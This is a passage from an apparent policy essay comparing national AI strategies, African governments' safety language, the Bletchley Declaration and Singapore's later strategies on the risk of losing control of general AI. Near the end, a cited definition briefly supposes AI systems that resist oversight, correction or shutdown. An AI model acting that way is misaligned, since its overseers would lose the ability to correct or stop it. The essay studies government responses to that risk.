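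Few of the strategies Faveri and Bhasin studied treat national security as a goal. In a footnote, they suggest that governments may have separate security strategies in which AI is one part. Their example is Canada's Defence Industrial Strategy of February 2026, which discusses AI throughout. Their definition of a national AI strategy excludes such documents, which makes gaps like this likely.

The explanation is plausible, but Faveri and Bhasin did not check it by reading the security strategies. It also does not fully apply to general AI. A defence plan is mostly about what armed forces can do with AI, so it could discuss general AI at length without considering whether anyone might lose control of it.

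Canada and Sweden would be good places to test the idea, because a complete reading of their strategies found no mention of general AI. If their defence plans or risk registers from the same years contained warnings about it, its absence from the strategies would be very weak evidence that the governments were unconcerned. The possibility of secret documents shouldn't count for much until somebody produces one, because it could be used to explain any omission.

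### Safety language in African strategies

Another way to test a strategy is to compare it with what the same government's leaders say in public. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) studied both for Africa. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also collected national strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries (12, according to their introduction) and the Union. They read every document in full because the collection was too small and varied for topic modelling.

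Iluobe and Selvan rated each strategy on its tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety, and how specific it was about institutions, monitoring and enforcement. They sorted the governments' speeches and statements by whether each mainly promoted growth, mainly stressed ethics and regulation, or combined the two.

They also separated "proximate" from "structural" safety. Proximate risks come from existing systems and include disinformation, biased algorithms, surveillance and cybercrime. Structural risks, which may grow as AI becomes more capable, include the concentration of power in a few states or companies, the weakening of democratic accountability and human oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. Loss of control is therefore only one of the structural risks.

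All 13 strategies strongly emphasised development. Attention to safety ranged from high in Nigeria and Morocco to low in six countries, and was overwhelmingly about proximate risks. Structural risks were "largely absent". Morocco emphasised the dangers of advanced AI most, in its policy framework and in public statements.

This is useful evidence because several of the strategies are recent. Faveri and Bhasin date Nigeria's and Zambia's to 2024 and Egypt's and Kenya's to 2025. The release of ChatGPT was evidently not enough to make these governments include long-term risks.

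The line between proximate and structural concerns is not firm. Iluobe and Selvan use Kenya's strategy to illustrate proximate concerns, citing its treatment of "data colonialism" and "platform power", but both look closer to their structural group, which includes concentrated power and dependence on technology from elsewhere. They also find structural risks "largely absent", but make the stronger claim in their conclusion that these risks are "seemingly given no attention at all".

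They warn that governments tend to promise more in their strategies than they can carry out, and that the safety language probably exceeds the institutions' capacity. They rely on other researchers for the claim about safety, and their own ratings don't show the shortfall, since they judged 12 of the 13 strategies "substantive" in institutional detail. But comparing their two sets of ratings gives the warning some support.

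| Country | Attention to safety in the strategy | Attention to safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |

The strategy scores higher than the speeches in four of the nine countries and lower only in South Africa. The gap is widest in Ethiopia, where safety gets considerable attention in the strategy, but the prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026 that "our slumber worries me more than AI". Leaders may have left safety to the specialists who drafted the strategies, or the specialists may have included it because readers now expect it. Either way, someone who read only the strategy would overestimate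 how much safety mattered to leaders.

Iluobe and Selvan consider several explanations for the neglect of long-term risks. One is that safety is like a luxury good, which governments turn to only after providing electricity, schools and hospitals. They accept part of this but point out that many of the harms have already occurred, as when altered audio clips helped to inflame ethnic tension during Kenya's 2022 elections. They also think safety looks like an obstacle to growth because public debate is optimistic and technology companies influence which issues reach the agenda.

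Their most convincing explanation is political. Disinformation and bias have identifiable victims, existing regulators can deal with both problems, and politicians are themselves victims of deepfakes. The risks from concentrated power and misaligned machines are more diffuse and uncertain, so even a minister who worries about them may not know what to propose.

This explanation also applies outside Africa. Canada, Sweden and Germany could afford to consider the risks of general AI, but none of their strategies counted here warns about them. Lack of money may explain why an African government does little about long-term risk, but it can't be the main reason governments in general leave the subject out.

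### The Bletchley Declaration as an outside check

Governments have also stated views on catastrophic risk outside their strategies. At a summit in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The countries were Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

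The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration agreed that the most capable AI models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They attributed substantial risks to misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is close to the British strategy's distinction between bad actors and unsafe technology. *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the declaration does not refer to human extinction or to AI taking over. The signatories promised to cooperate and to act "as appropriate", which leaves each government to decide what that means.

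Six of the 12 countries in the count agreed to the Declaration.

| In the strategies of 2017–2021 | Agreed to the Declaration | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Risk mention | United Kingdom | Russia |
| Another mention of general AI | China, Germany, India | Denmark, Finland, Norway |
| No mention | Canada | Estonia, Sweden |
| Open | Netherlands | |

Publishing a warning did not predict whether a government agreed. One of the two governments that had published a warning agreed, as did four of the nine that had not. The Dutch plan is in neither group because its classification remains open. Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Sweden did not agree individually, but they belong to the European Union, which agreed as a body. If the EU's agreement counts for its members, only Norway and Russia did not agree.

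Absence from the list is weak evidence of indifference. The list names the countries represented at a meeting Britain hosted, so a government could be missing because it was not invited. That may well be true of Russia, which was then in the second year of its full-scale war against Ukraine.

Canada's government mentioned no danger in 2017, and India's planners described general AI as a long way off in 2018, yet both governments later agreed that AI could cause catastrophic harm and that control was a problem. A strategy's failure to mention a danger is therefore weak evidence of what the government will sign a few years later.

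Canada and India may not have been worried when they wrote their strategies. ChatGPT appeared between the strategies and the Declaration, and officials may have changed their minds because of it. Agreeing to a common text is also easier than drafting a warning, and refusing would have attracted attention. A government's agreement to the Declaration therefore doesn't show whether it was already worried, became worried in 2023, or went along to be polite.

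Signing the Declaration did not necessarily change later strategies either. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all agreed to it, and all three score medium-high or high for safety in Iluobe and Selvan's ratings, compared with three of the other ten countries. But Kenya's 2025 strategy and Nigeria's 2024 strategy, both published after their governments had agreed that AI could cause catastrophic harm, concentrate on near-term problems.

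### Second editions of strategies

Comparing two strategies from the same government works better, because their purpose and intended readers stay roughly the same. Singapore published its first strategy in 2019 and its second on 4 December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit. Deputy prime minister Lawrence Wong launched the second at a conference for more than 100 AI experts, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0 to Uplift Singapore's Social and Economic Potential* (2023).

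Its sentence on "loss of control and existential risks" is more explicit than anything in the 12 countries' strategies from before ChatGPT. It is a risk mention, but a cautious one. It attributes the "fears" to unnamed people, and the government says only that it "remains open to engaging with all perspectives". The government says it will start with reliable and unbiased models and with preventing misuse such as scams and cyberattacks. Loss of control is not among these starting points, although the government does plan research "around alignment and evaluations".

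According to the OECD's entry on the strategy, *National AI Strategy 2.0* (2025), Singapore wrote a new edition because concern about safety had grown. The entry's examples are attacks on AI models and the difficulty of understanding how large language models reach their answers. Loss of control is not among them, so the sentence in the strategy looks like an acknowledgement of the wider debate, and probably of the Bletchley summit.

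Singapore updated its AI strategy on 20 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The new chapter on trust doesn't mention existential risk or loss of control. The government had done more in the meantime, however, so counting mentions would give the misleading impression that it had become less concerned. In April 2025 it brought together over 100 safety experts from 11 countries, who wrote *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). One section covers assessing the risk that advanced systems come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The update also plans more safety research and a regional centre for AI testing, and the government is considering a general law on AI. Britain, by contrast, gave a clear warning in 2021 to 2022 but did little visible work.

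Spain's cabinet approved a second strategy on 14 May 2024 to reinforce the one it began in 2020, according to datos.gob.es (2024), the government's open-data portal. The slides that accompany the Government of Spain's *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial 2024* (2024) list three reasons for it, which are that AI was developing fast, that it should be ethical, responsible and transparent, and that it was already benefiting the economy. None of these concerns danger from more capable systems. But slides can omit parts of a strategy, just as a law firm's summary of the British strategy left out the passage on general AI. Spain's position therefore remains unclear until someone searches the full text of both editions.

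The American case depends on critics' reading of the plan. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) describe the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 as an outline of short- and medium-term steps. They argue that such plans don't fully consider the challenge, and want a national strategy that extends to general AI and superintelligence. Their criticism concerns the plan's scope and doesn't establish whether it mentions general AI. In all three countries, the later documents concentrate on computing power, adoption or economic advantage, even though AI had become much more capable since the first editions.

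### Better evidence of concern

A government can copy a sentence about risk more easily than it can fund work, hire staff, set up testing bodies or pass laws, because each of these requires giving something up. These measures still need careful interpretation.

Spain planned to spend €1.5 billion on its strategy in 2024 and 2025, mostly from European funds, including €90 million to improve the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer. Such totals show that a government cares about AI, but not whether it fears losing control of it. The relevant figure is the amount set aside for research on that problem, preferably as a share of all AI spending. Comparing absolute sums would make every poor country look unconcerned, and Iluobe and Selvan's point about scarce resources is a reason not to draw that conclusion.

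Staff numbers have the same weakness unless they count people who study safety. Singapore's 2023 strategy sets a target of 15,000 AI practitioners, but none of its 15 actions sets a target for safety researchers. A small team with access to ministers might be better evidence of concern than a large training programme.

The key document for a testing body is its mandate. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its remit. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both countries agreed to the same sentence in the Bletchley Declaration, so their mandates show a difference in priorities that the Declaration does not. Even including loss of control in a mandate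 need not mean alarm, since the same paper finds the evidence for loss-of-control scenarios weak and still recommends that governments keep watching for the abilities that would make them possible.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) applies a test to laws and rules that would also work for strategies. It separates provisions that act on a risk specific to general-purpose AI from those that only cite recent advances as a reason to do something else. Loss of control counts as such a risk, and covers systems that people cannot reliably correct, interrupt or shut down, that resist oversight, or that repeatedly improve themselves. Singapore's 2023 sentence would fail the test because no duty or programme follows from it directly. A rule requiring developers to show that they could shut a system down would pass, even if it did not contain the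 words "general AI".

Most of this evidence comes too late for the strategies of 2017 to 2022. Researchers studying those years would have to look for smaller pieces of evidence, such as grants for alignment research, replies to consultations, job descriptions and minutes of meetings. Britain's promise of a horizon-scanning function for AI safety is a good one to check because it had a deadline. A freedom-of-information request might turn up a job advertisement or an internal report from 2022, which would show that somebody in government had started the work.
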